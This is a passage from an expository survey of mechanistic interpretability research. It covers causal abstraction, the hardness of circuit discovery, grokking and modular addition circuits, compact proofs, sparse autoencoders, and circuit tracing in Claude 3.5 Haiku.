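Sutter and colleagues reached a more sweeping conclusion about causal abstraction, a popular way of testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. One of their tests uses sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". A simple algorithm records whether the giver was named first or second, then names the other person. To test whether the network does this, researchers replace the part of its activations that supposedly holds this record with the same part from a sentence in which the first person named is the giver. If the network then answers "Kristi", it has behaved as the algorithm would.

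To do this, researchers need an alignment map, which translates between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. They usually allow only linear maps, which amounts to assuming that features are directions. Sutter and colleagues proved that if any reversible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs it, provided that:

- the possible inputs can be counted, as with sentences or digital images;
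- no layer loses information, so different inputs always leave different activations;
- in every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough units, in a suitable order, to pair with the algorithm's steps;
- the network gives the right answers to begin with.

The paper argues that most of these conditions hold, at least approximately, for networks in practical use. The conditions also suggest why the result is true. Since each input produces different activations, an unrestricted map can identify the input from its activations and choose new ones that produce whatever answer the algorithm requires. The algorithm's computation then takes place in the map. Sullivan's argument that networks represent their targets relied on a key, and this theorem shows what can go wrong if the key is unrestricted.

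Their experiments show that such maps can be found in practice. With flexible maps, they matched the algorithm for names to language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, and the swaps gave the predicted answer every time. On a different task, comparing pairs of items, linear maps worked noticeably worse in a small network's third layer. This pattern, which an earlier study had also seen, might have suggested where the network does its comparing, but it disappeared with flexible maps.

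The theorem proves that a matching map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples or that it will work on new inputs. One of the three algorithms that Sutter and colleagues tried on the comparison task never did better than about 50%, even with flexible maps, though they attributed this to the maps still not being powerful enough. Trained networks also differed from random ones. In the largest language model they tested, with 410 million weights, simple maps failed at first and improved during training, and a linear map came close to a perfect match only at the end.

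The simplicity of the map therefore seems to be part of the evidence, but nobody has a principled rule for how simple it must be. Researchers who allow only linear maps will miss whatever a network stores in other ways, but with no restrictions they can find any structure they look for. Researchers had the same argument about probes years earlier, because a powerful enough probe can learn a task by itself. Sutter and colleagues say that the argument about probes remains unsettled.

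Williams and colleagues question whether a network must have a single correct breakdown into parts. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without deciding which is the real level, and choose the level that suits their purpose. This is a good reply when two explanations differ in level of detail, such as an account of a neuron's firing and an account of the ion channels that make it fire, but a poor one to the random language models, because explaining how a network does something it can't do serves no purpose. Where two explanations conflict, researchers can look for a new input or intervention on which they predict different outcomes. For the two groups of units that compute "exclusive or", they would have to remove both at once.

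### How hard it is to find a circuit

Even if a network has a good explanation, a computer may take too long to find it. Any selection of a network's parts is a candidate circuit. Selecting from 20 units gives about a million candidates, and selecting from 100 gives about 10³⁰. A computer that checked a billion candidates per second would need about 40 trillion years to check all 10³⁰. There might be a shortcut, just as there are ways to find the quickest route on a map without trying every route.

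Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, examined whether such shortcuts exist. They precisely defined many versions of the task, such as finding the smallest circuit that reproduces a network's behaviour on one input, or on all inputs. They proved that many of these are intractable for simple layered networks, meaning that no method can solve every case in a reasonable time unless computer scientists are wrong about a large family of problems they have long believed to be hard.

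Proofs of this kind translate a known hard problem into the new one. A standard hard problem is finding a group of, say, 50 people in a large town who all know each other. If a researcher can turn any town into a network that has a small circuit exactly when the town has such a group, then a fast method for finding small circuits would also find the groups.

Accepting a roughly correct answer doesn't always make the task easier. *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (Adolfi and van Rooij, 2023) concluded that the task remains hard even after researchers overcome many other obstacles, and that it can't be approximated efficiently. The 2025 paper extends such results to several kinds of approximation. It also proves that some more modest questions about circuits can be answered efficiently, so how hard the search is depends a good deal on what researchers ask for.

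These worst-case results show that almost certainly no method works quickly on every possible network. The networks on which a method fails may be ones that someone constructed from a puzzle about acquaintances, and a network that learned to recognise birds might be much easier to analyse. Training is the best example of this gap. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest, among others, proved in 1988 that training is intractable in the worst case even for tiny networks, but engineers have since trained enormous ones.

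The comparison with training isn't entirely reassuring, because engineers can check a trained network on new data and see whether an imperfect method has worked well enough. Someone who finds a circuit of 40 units has no such easy way to check whether a circuit of 12 would have done the same job. Guarantees about a particular circuit would help, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) is about finding circuits automatically with such guarantees.

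*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) goes further and argues that, under certain assumptions, reverse engineering is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can always succeed, however long it runs. The argument uses Rice's theorem, according to which no program can decide for every program whether its behaviour has some given property. That theorem concerns programs that might run for ever. A network with a fixed number of layers always finishes, and if its inputs are digital images of a fixed size, there are only finitely many to try. The obstacle for such a network is the time needed, which may be absurdly long. The paper also gives examples of systems that people can reverse engineer.

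### The prospect of a theory of deep learning

Networks may still obey simple laws. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that such laws are already emerging, though they are not mainly about circuits. They want a mechanics of learning, comparable to the branches of physics that describe how forces move objects. In training, the "object" is the network's full set of weights, and the "forces" come from the data and the rule for updating the weights. Researchers can measure every weight at every step, so the paper attributes the difficulty to complexity rather than to anything hidden.

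A theory of training has to track details of the weights that a description of the finished network can ignore. A unit with weights of 2 and 3 and a unit with weights of 4 and 1.5 both turn an input of 1 into 6. Suppose the correct output is 5, and we train each unit for one step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.01. The first unit's output falls to about 5.74 and the second's to about 5.64, so they no longer compute the same function.

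Simon and colleagues point to five kinds of evidence. Researchers have solved some simplified networks exactly, and they understand others in the limit of infinite width or depth. They have found simple laws for overall quantities such as the error on new data. They can separate the effects of some training settings from everything else, and they see similar behaviour in very different networks.

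One of the laws concerns the step size. Suppose the loss depends on a single weight w and equals kw²/2, where k measures how sharply the curve bends. With a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies w by 1 − 0.1k. If k is 10, the weight reaches the bottom of the curve in one step. If k is 30, it goes from 1 to −2, then 4, then −8, and keeps growing. Training diverges in this way whenever k is above 20, which is 2 divided by the step size. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues studied real networks trained on all their data at every step. They found that the sharpest bend in the loss tends to rise to about this limit and then stay near it, a pattern that people can predict and test without knowing what any unit represents.

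Scaling laws are similar. They describe how error falls as engineers add data, computing power or weights. If the error were proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −0.1, ten times as much data would reduce it by about 21%. Engineers use such laws to decide how to divide a computing budget. Even so, Simon and colleagues admit that engineers still find most training methods by trial and error and that theory has little influence on everyday practice. Their title is a forecast, and no one has yet joined the supporting results into a single theory.

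The sensitivity to random starting weights that Stein and Raidl describe doesn't rule out a theory of how training behaves on average. Their example is a ball on the ridge of a roof, which may roll down either side depending on the slightest push. Nobody can say which way one ball will roll, but if the pushes are random and equally likely in both directions, about half of a thousand balls will roll each way. Simon and colleagues want laws of that sort, about averages and overall quantities, and they are willing to give up detail to get them. Still, Stein and Raidl include large-scale effects, such as how quickly training settles down, among the things that people don't fully understand, so it isn't safe to assume that every average will turn out to be simple.

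Physicists can relate the pressure of a gas to its temperature without tracking individual molecules, and a mature mechanics of learning might work at the same level. It would also describe hidden representations, but mostly through their overall statistics. Simon and colleagues expect it to play the role of physics in deep learning, and the study of particular features and circuits to play the role of biology. Sharkey and colleagues, by contrast, define understanding a network partly as being able to predict what it will do from knowledge of its mechanisms, even on arbitrary inputs. A hospital might use a scaling law to predict that a network trained on twice as many scans would misread 3% of them instead of 4%, but a doctor couldn't use that law to determine whether the network had misread a particular scan.

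## Small networks explained in full

Researchers have come closest to predicting a network's behavior from its mechanisms when the network is very small and trained on a task with exact answers. In a few cases they tried to explain the whole network. Others then checked these explanations, and some turned out to be incomplete.

### Addition on a clock

A nine-hour shift that starts at 7 o'clock ends at 4. Each hour on a 12-hour clock takes up 30 degrees, so 7 is at 210 degrees and 9 is at 270. These add up to 480 degrees, and subtracting a full turn of 360 leaves 120, which is 4 o'clock. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12.

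Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 plus 50 gives 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon memorised those pairs but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this kind of delayed improvement grokking.

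The network began with a separate list of random values for each number. After training, Nanda and colleagues put the lists in numerical order and analysed them with a Fourier transform, which breaks a series of values into waves. Almost everything in the lists came from waves at six frequencies, and the later parts of the network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A wave of frequency 14 completes 14 cycles as the numbers run from 0 to 113.

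The network stores an angle as a cosine and a sine, which are the coordinates of a point on the circle. Adding the coordinates of two points does not add their angles, but two identities from school trigonometry do the job:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For 7 o'clock, the cosine is −0.87 and the sine is −0.5. For 9 o'clock, they are 0 and −1. The identities give −0.5 and 0.87, the cosine and sine of 120 degrees, or 4 o'clock. The network then scores every possible answer C by cos(A + B − C), which is highest when C matches the sum. On the 12-hour clock, 4 would score 1, its neighbours 3 and 5 would score 0.87, and 10, on the opposite side, would score −1.

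With 113 hours on the clock, one frequency is not enough to separate the right answer clearly from every wrong one. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 lands almost exactly where the right one does, because 8 × 14 is 112, one hour short of a full turn. It scores 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. If the network adds the scores from all five frequencies with equal weight, the right answer gets 5 and the answer that is wrong by 8 gets only about 1.4.

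### Taking the waves away

The explanation could be a coincidence, so Nanda and colleagues tested it by intervening on the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its output made its predictions much worse, while removing everything except those frequencies cut the already tiny loss by 70%. They also found ten directions in the hidden layer's activations, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Keeping only those directions halved the loss, and removing them made the network do worse than random guessing.

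Of the 512 hidden units, 433 closely followed a simple formula built from the sines and cosines of one frequency. Replacing all 433 units with their formulas raised the loss by only 3% and left the accuracy unchanged.

The explanation also accounted for the network's sudden improvement. Nanda and colleagues tracked how much the network relied on the five frequencies and found that its method for adding angles had developed gradually while accuracy on new pairs was still poor. The sudden improvement came later, as training removed what the network had memorised, but they could not predict when the improvement would happen.

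These tests are much stronger evidence than a working probe, because they show that the network depends on the waves and on little else. The researchers wrote that they had fully reverse engineered the algorithm. That fairly describes what this network calculates, but 79 hidden units did not fit the formulas closely, and the result did not show that other networks would solve the problem the same way.

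### The same answers by another route

Later that year, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found similar networks that did not add angles. They used addition modulo 59 and compared an ordinary one-layer transformer with one whose attention was fixed to give both numbers equal weight. Both placed the numbers on circles, but the ordinary transformer added angles, a method the researchers named the Clock, while the other used a method they named the Pizza.

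The Pizza method takes the midpoint between two points on the circle. Here is how it would work on a 12-hour clock for pairs that add up to 4:

| Pair | Direction of midpoint | Direction doubled | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 9 | 240° | 480°, or 120° | 0.87 |
| 1 and 3 | 60° | 120° | 0.87 |
| 12 and 4 | 60° | 120° | 0.5 |
| 5 and 11 | none | none | 0 |

The midpoints of all pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre, and each answer has its own line. Doubling the midpoint's angle gives the answer. But 5 and 11 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the clock, which lies on every line. No two of 59 evenly spaced points are exactly opposite, but some pairs are nearly opposite, and the network can easily get them wrong. It compensates by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one circle can be close together on another.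 When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, accuracy fell to 33%.

The Clock method has to multiply its inputs, which attention makes possible. The Pizza method needs only absolute values, which ReLU units can easily compute. When Zhong and colleagues gradually increased the influence of attention, networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock.

The Pizza network could be identified because it favoured the correct answer less strongly when its inputs were nearly opposite. Neither the circles nor the answers, which were all correct in both networks, could show which method each network used. On a single circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the Pizza network's scores. The Clock formula still explained about 75%, so a researcher who tried only that formula might have wrongly accepted it.

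Many networks used neither method. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers in the study arranged the numbers in circles, and about 10% of those with two to four layers did. Some of the others arranged them in lines or twisted loops, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain most of those.

Clock and Pizza may still be versions of one method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. On a 12-hour clock, the theorem says that the remainders after dividing an hour by 3 and by 4 are enough to identify it. Remainders of 1 and 0 can only mean 4 o'clock. In the networks, each frequency narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, such as those about 8 apart at frequency 14, and the answer is the number the sets have in common. *On the geometry and topology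 of representations* (2025) likewise reports that units in the first layer follow the same simple formula in several network designs. Researchers can therefore treat the two methods as one when describing what the networks have in common, but they still have to tell them apart to predict which sums a damaged network will get wrong.

### How a good explanation can be incomplete

A group, in mathematics, is a set with a rule for combining any two members into another member, where the rule meets certain conditions. The hours on a clock form a group, and so do the 120 ways of shuffling five cards, since one shuffle followed by another is also a shuffle. Two teams reached different conclusions after studying networks that had learned to combine members of such groups.

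In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed that the networks turn each shuffle into a matrix, a grid of numbers, and multiply the two matrices. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander and colleagues proposed that each unit corresponds to a class of shuffles, such as those that move the second card to the fifth place. The unit stays near zero if the combined shuffle belongs to the class, and otherwise raises the scores of answers outside the class.

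Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied the same kind of network and found that both teams' descriptions of individual units were correct for every network they examined. But Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how ReLU units could multiply matrices, and the account by Stander and colleagues fitted many different sets of weights, including some that would work badly. The account of modular addition had a similar gap. Wu and colleagues cite later work by Yip and colleagues, who explained how ReLU units can multiply by, in effect, estimating an area from thin strips.

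Wu and colleagues proposed that the networks contain a small set of points that the shuffles rearrange, such as five evenly spaced points for five cards, with at least one unit for every pair of points. This explained why networks in the earlier results learned one kind of matrix more often than another of the same size. By their account, the common kind needs at least 25 units and the rarer kind at least 100.

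Stander and colleagues tested their account with interventions, and the results agreed with it. Wu and colleagues repeated those interventions on a network that could not have worked in the way the account described, and the results again agreed with the account. Passing these tests was therefore weak evidence for the account, although failing them could have counted against it.

Even careful researchers can make this error. They find a striking and real pattern in a network, then add a plausible explanation of how the parts combine. The explanation seems to work because the network gets the right answers, and the tests mostly check the pattern that suggested it. To catch the error, someone has to ask whether the explanation is enough to show that the network will get the answers right.

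### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The explanation is that attention to a number increases by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up in its size, and the network copies whichever number it attends to most.

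Running such a network on all 16.8 million possible inputs proves how accurate it is. This takes a lot of computation but no understanding of how the network works. If the explanation of the network is right, a proof can skip most of this computation. For example, the network must get the input 7, 20, 50, 3 right if it gets all the relevant simpler inputs right, such as 7, 7, 50, 3 and 20, 20, 50, 3.

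The proof has to assume the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. Suppose the explanation implies that the right answer is ahead by 5 points. If the unexplained parts could shift that lead by at most 3 points, the network must be right. If they could shift it by 6, the proof has to count the case as a failure, even if the network answers correctly.

| Proof | Calculations, roughly | Guaranteed accuracy, on average |
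|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use the network's separate pathways and check simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use how attention depends on size | 2 million | 70.2% |

A better explanation allows a shorter proof of the same guarantee, or a stronger guarantee from a proof of the same length. The last proof in the table also uses the fact that some parts of the network hardly vary. Without that fact, it would have guaranteed only 35% for about the same amount of computing.

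Wu and colleagues applied the method to 100 networks trained on shuffles. The account based on classes of shuffles guaranteed nothing for any of them. Their own account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, in about a third of the time it took to try every input, but guaranteed nothing for roughly half. When they examined the failures, they found that many of those networks did not work as they had thought.

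A proof can fail even when the explanation is right, because it may overestimate the error. The main difficulty is small errors, which often cancel out in practice. Researchers who can't show why they cancel have to assume in the proof that they add up. In one attempt, Gross and colleagues approximated several parts of the network separately, and the worst possible combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel, which would be a serious problem in networks with many layers.

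*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) argues that these proofs are valuable because they test an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. But they test simplicity for a computer, so a short proof could still give nobody a feel for what the network will do. Gross and colleagues also admit that their proofs did not lead to any really new insights.

### Networks with most of their connections removed

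Engineers can also train networks to be easier to understand. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with transformers trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, so that each unit had only a few connections. In the sparsest networks, about one weight in 1,000 stayed nonzero.

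They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well. One circuit, which chooses the quotation mark that closes a piece of text, has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One of its units detects an opening quotation mark, and another registers whether it is single or double. An attention head finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

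Another circuit, with 7 nodes and 4 connections, determines whether a list closes with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the text so far, and checks whether the average is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets among 10 symbols average 0.2, so the network correctly writes two closing brackets. Among 20 symbols they average 0.1, and the network writes only one. Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that long lists would cause this mistake, and both the whole network and ordinary networks of similar ability made it. This is good evidence of understanding in de Regt and Dieks's sense, since the researchers foresaw a failure by thinking about the mechanism.

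For a network of a given size, making the weights sparser makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger networks improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues have had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They call sparse networks extremely inefficient to train and run, and doubt that such networks will ever match the most capable models. They interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. They have also linked a sparse network to an ordinary one in order to explain the ordinary one, with some preliminary results.

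*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary networks. The exact size of a weight can still depend on an arbitrary choice of scale, but its role is clear if it is the only link between a bracket detector and a unit that tracks nesting.

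### Splitting the weights of an ordinary network

Another approach leaves the network as it is and looks for a better way to divide up its weights. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and each output is 3 times one input plus 1 times the other:

| | Weights for output 1 | Weights for output 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | 3, 1 | 1, 3 |
| Part P | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Part Q | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |

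P and Q add up to the whole layer. P responds to the sum of the inputs and Q to the difference between them. Q can therefore be removed without changing the outputs when the inputs are 5 and 5, and P can be removed when they are 5 and −5. All four original weights affect the outputs for both pairs, so P and Q show more clearly than the weights what the layer does with these inputs.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a method that automatically splits a network's weights into parts. The parts should add up to the original weights and be as simple as possible, and the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) used a different method for the same aims, and *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended that work to small transformers.

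In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) then split a complete language model into parts. The model has four layers and 67 million weights, and is apparently the largest decomposed in this way. Their method looks for the most damaging way to remove the parts that supposedly don't matter for a given input. If the output changes little even then, there is better reason to believe that the network wasn't using those parts. They report that most parts have recognisable roles, that some attention behaviour is spread over several heads, and that they could change how the model predicts emotions by editing its weights by hand.

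Editing a model predictably is a useful test, because a misleading account of its weights would probably lead to the wrong edit. But Bushnaq and colleagues call the edit a proof of concept, and they note that calling such parts a network's true mechanisms assumes that larger networks have true mechanisms.

### Why the result does not simply scale up

The work on modular addition shows that people can recover an algorithm that nobody wrote. The network was therefore not essentially opaque in Humphreys's sense, at least for the question of how it adds. Researchers can say what the waves stand for, how they combine and which interventions will make the answer wrong. They can also connect the waves to the target, because numbers under modular addition form a circle. In this respect the trained network resembles an analogue model whose parts people labelled after it was built.

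But the researchers knew in advance exactly what the network had to compute. They could recognise sines and cosines as a sensible way to add because the mathematics was centuries old, and they could check every possible input. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words has about 10⁹⁴ possible inputs of 20 words, far too many to check. There is also no exact rule for how most of them should continue, so it is not clear what a proof of accuracy would have to show. Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work to explain one circuit, and they point out that larger models use many more circuits for much harder tasks.

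Findings from small networks would carry over to large ones more easily if networks tended to develop the same features and circuits. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) describes this idea, the universality hypothesis, as a possible bridge from toy models to the most advanced ones. The evidence from modular addition is mixed. Clock and Pizza networks are similar at an abstract level, but changing how much a network relies on attention can switch it from one method to the other. Someone studying a large language model could reasonably look for circles where it does arithmetic, but would still have to find out how the model uses them.

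## Features and circuits found in large language models

Nobody has a list of everything a large language model might represent, so researchers can't check for each item the way they looked for waves in networks that add. They need a method that generates candidate features without such a list. They have most often used the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the language model's activations.

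### How a sparse autoencoder works

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the standard version. It has two parts. An encoder takes a layer's activations, x, and produces a much longer list of numbers, z, with one number for the strength of each feature:

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

Because of the ReLU, the encoder can leave most features out. A decoder stores a direction for each feature, multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results. This gives a reconstruction of the original activations, written x̂. Training adjusts both parts to lower

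loss = (squared distance between x and x̂) + λ × (sum of the strengths in z).

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises every feature the encoder uses, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. The list often has 16 to 64 times as many features as the layer has units.

Suppose a layer has two units, and the list contains "French" with the direction (1, 0), "law" with (0, 1) and "French law" with (0.6, 0.8). A French contract produces the activations (3, 4). The encoder could represent these as French at 3 and law at 4, or as French law at 5. Both reconstruct (3, 4) exactly, but if λ is 1, the loss is 7 for the first and 5 for the second, so training favours the second. Lowering French law to 4.5 reduces the loss further. The reconstruction is then (2.7, 3.6), the squared error is 0.25 and the total loss is 4.75. So the penalty that keeps descriptions short also favours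 very specific features and gives them values that are too low. A popular newer design, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps a fixed number of the strongest features.

At this point a feature is only a position in a list. To name it, researchers run a lot of text through the language model, collect the passages where the feature is strongest, and ask another language model what they have in common. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to score the label. In simulation, a language model reads the label and predicts how strongly the feature will respond to each word. In detection, it picks out the passages that should activate the feature. In fuzzing, it sees passages with certain words marked and judges whether those are the words that activate the feature. All three methods test how well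 the label describes when the feature is active, but not what the network does with the feature.

In 2023, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* and a study by Trenton Bricken and colleagues applied the method to small transformers and found features for things like DNA sequences and legal terms. In 2024, researchers scaled it up to Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 and several open models. Some hoped to list every feature in a model and then check, for example, that the model would never lie.

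### Whether the features belong to the network

Autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn different features, which suggests that a network may not have a single true list of them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched features across autoencoders and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 (an angle of about 45 degrees or less) for both the encoder weights and the decoder weights. In a small model, Pythia 160M, two autoencoders shared 42% of their roughly 33,000 features. In Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with 131,000 features shared 30%.

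Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One autoencoder had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 on detection. Its closest match in the other autoencoder responded to fragments inside longer words. Even with nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in one had no counterpart in the other eight. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an autoencoder is a useful way to divide up the activations, but that people should not treat its features as a full list of what the model uses.

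How many features are shared depends on the design. Earlier studies of GPT-2 found that more than 90% were shared, but they used shorter lists of features and the older ReLU design, which Paulo and Belrose found to be more stable than TopK.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a partial defence. For each feature, they estimated how likely a similar one was to appear in another autoencoder. Most of an autoencoder's ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions came from the stable features. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text. The 30% figure counts every feature equally, so these results make it less alarming. But stability only shows that the method keeps finding a feature, which it might do even if the feature reflected the text rather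 than anything the network learned.

Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models with random weights. In many settings, especially in the larger models, the labels for the autoencoders' features scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models. A control that replaced every word with fresh noise scored no better than chance, so the scores do measure something. An untrained network still passes along information about which word it received, and an autoencoder can find that information.

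Features in the random networks tended to respond to one word or a handful of words, while features in later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range. So a good average score for readability is poor evidence that a model learned its features, but the result doesn't show that a trained model's features are worthless.

Korznikov and colleagues tested four autoencoder designs on artificial data whose true features they had chosen. They packed 3,200 features into 100 units, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. All four designs reconstructed about 71% of the variation in the activations. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, but the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the others almost none. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations well while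 finding very few of the true features.

They then trained autoencoders on real language models while holding some parts at or near random values. These did almost as well on the usual tests:

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Readability of labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Picking out known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

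One of the partly random versions still left plenty of room for learning. Each direction could move as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above, so it could reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature that was originally at right angles to it. The evidence from artificial data is more worrying, because the right answers were known.

### Features that curve

Sparse autoencoders assume that each feature is a direction. Days of the week don't fit this well because they repeat in a cycle, and a straight line would put Sunday and Monday at opposite ends. In 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues reported that language models arrange the days in a circle, like the numbers in the small networks that learned clock addition. When the researchers asked models questions such as which day comes two days after Saturday and changed the day's position on the circle, the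 answers changed to match.

Circles may explain some of the disagreement between autoencoders. An autoencoder can describe any point on a circle with three directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, using only positive strengths. Another can do it equally well with directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each direction in the first set is 60 degrees from its nearest neighbours in the second, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so Paulo and Belrose's test would find no shared features even though both autoencoders had found the same circle. In Gerasimov and colleagues' similar result with artificial data, autoencoders reliably found the same small region of the activations but divided it differently each time.

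In 2025, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line in text with a fixed line width. The model receives text in chunks, not single characters, so it has to keep track of how many characters the current line contains. It represents this count as a position along a curve that winds through a few dimensions. Attention heads rotate the curve so that later layers can compare the count with the line width.

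A practical advantage of representing the count on a curve is that a weighted sum can be highest near a particular count, such as 41, and lower on both sides. If the count were a position on a straight line, the sum could only rise or fall steadily as the count rose. A sparse autoencoder splits such a curve into several features, each active over a range of counts. Each feature has a sensible label, but someone who looked at them one at a time could miss that together they form a single scale.

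### Tracing a circuit in a language model

In March 2025, Anthropic published two studies of how features work together. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explained the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

A transformer's layers contain attention heads and blocks of ordinary units that process the information at each position in the text. Researchers trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the output of these blocks. Each of its features takes its input from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. Substituting the features for the blocks produces a replacement model, whose parts people have a better chance of understanding.

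The replacement model only roughly approximates the original. The best one for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next word as the original in about half of the test cases, which excluded words that the original predicted easily or incorrectly. The researchers therefore build a corrected copy for each prompt. They measure the difference between the replacement and the original at every point, add it back as an "error node", and reuse the original's attention patterns. The corrected copy gives exactly the same output as the original, but because the corrections guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

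The researchers then draw a graph of influences. The size of the arrow from one feature to another is the first feature's activation times the weight between them. To use invented numbers, suppose "Texas" is active at 4 and its weight into "say Austin" is 0.5, while "say a capital" is active at 3 with a weight of 1. "Say Austin" then receives 2 from "Texas" and 3 from "say a capital", so two-fifths of its input comes from "Texas". Real graphs can have millions of arrows. An automatic procedure cuts the number of features and other nodes to about a tenth, while losing about 20% of the behaviour explained, and the researchers sort related features into groups by hand.

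The last step is to intervene on the original model. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph had one route from Dallas through Texas to Austin and a shortcut that skipped Texas. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated California features they had found with a prompt about Oakland. The model then output "Sacramento", so the step through Texas mattered in the original model as well as in the replacement.

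The researchers also found signs of planning in poetry. When the first line of a couplet ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model started the second line. When the researchers injected features for a chosen word in 25 poems, the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time. They found planning features in only about half of the poems they examined, perhaps because the transcoder had missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

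### Adding 36 and 59

When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one set of features estimates the answer by combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get around 92. Another set combines the last digits, 6 and 9, to get a number ending in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

The step that combines 6 and 9 is like an entry in an addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain that the model needs such entries as an intermediate step because a single unit can't reliably pick out the pairs of numbers that have a given sum. A unit adds an amount that depends on the first number to an amount that depends on the second, and becomes active if the total is high enough. If a unit is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, neither of which makes 5, because these pairs use the same four amounts.

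The researchers could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and see exactly when each feature was active. This exposed mistakes in labels they had based on ordinary text. For instance, they had mislabeled the feature for 6 + 9 as a feature for any total ending in 5. The same feature was also active in unexpected places, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 1959 to the volume number gives the year of publication, which is 1995 for volume 36. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 + 9, the model changed the year to 1998.

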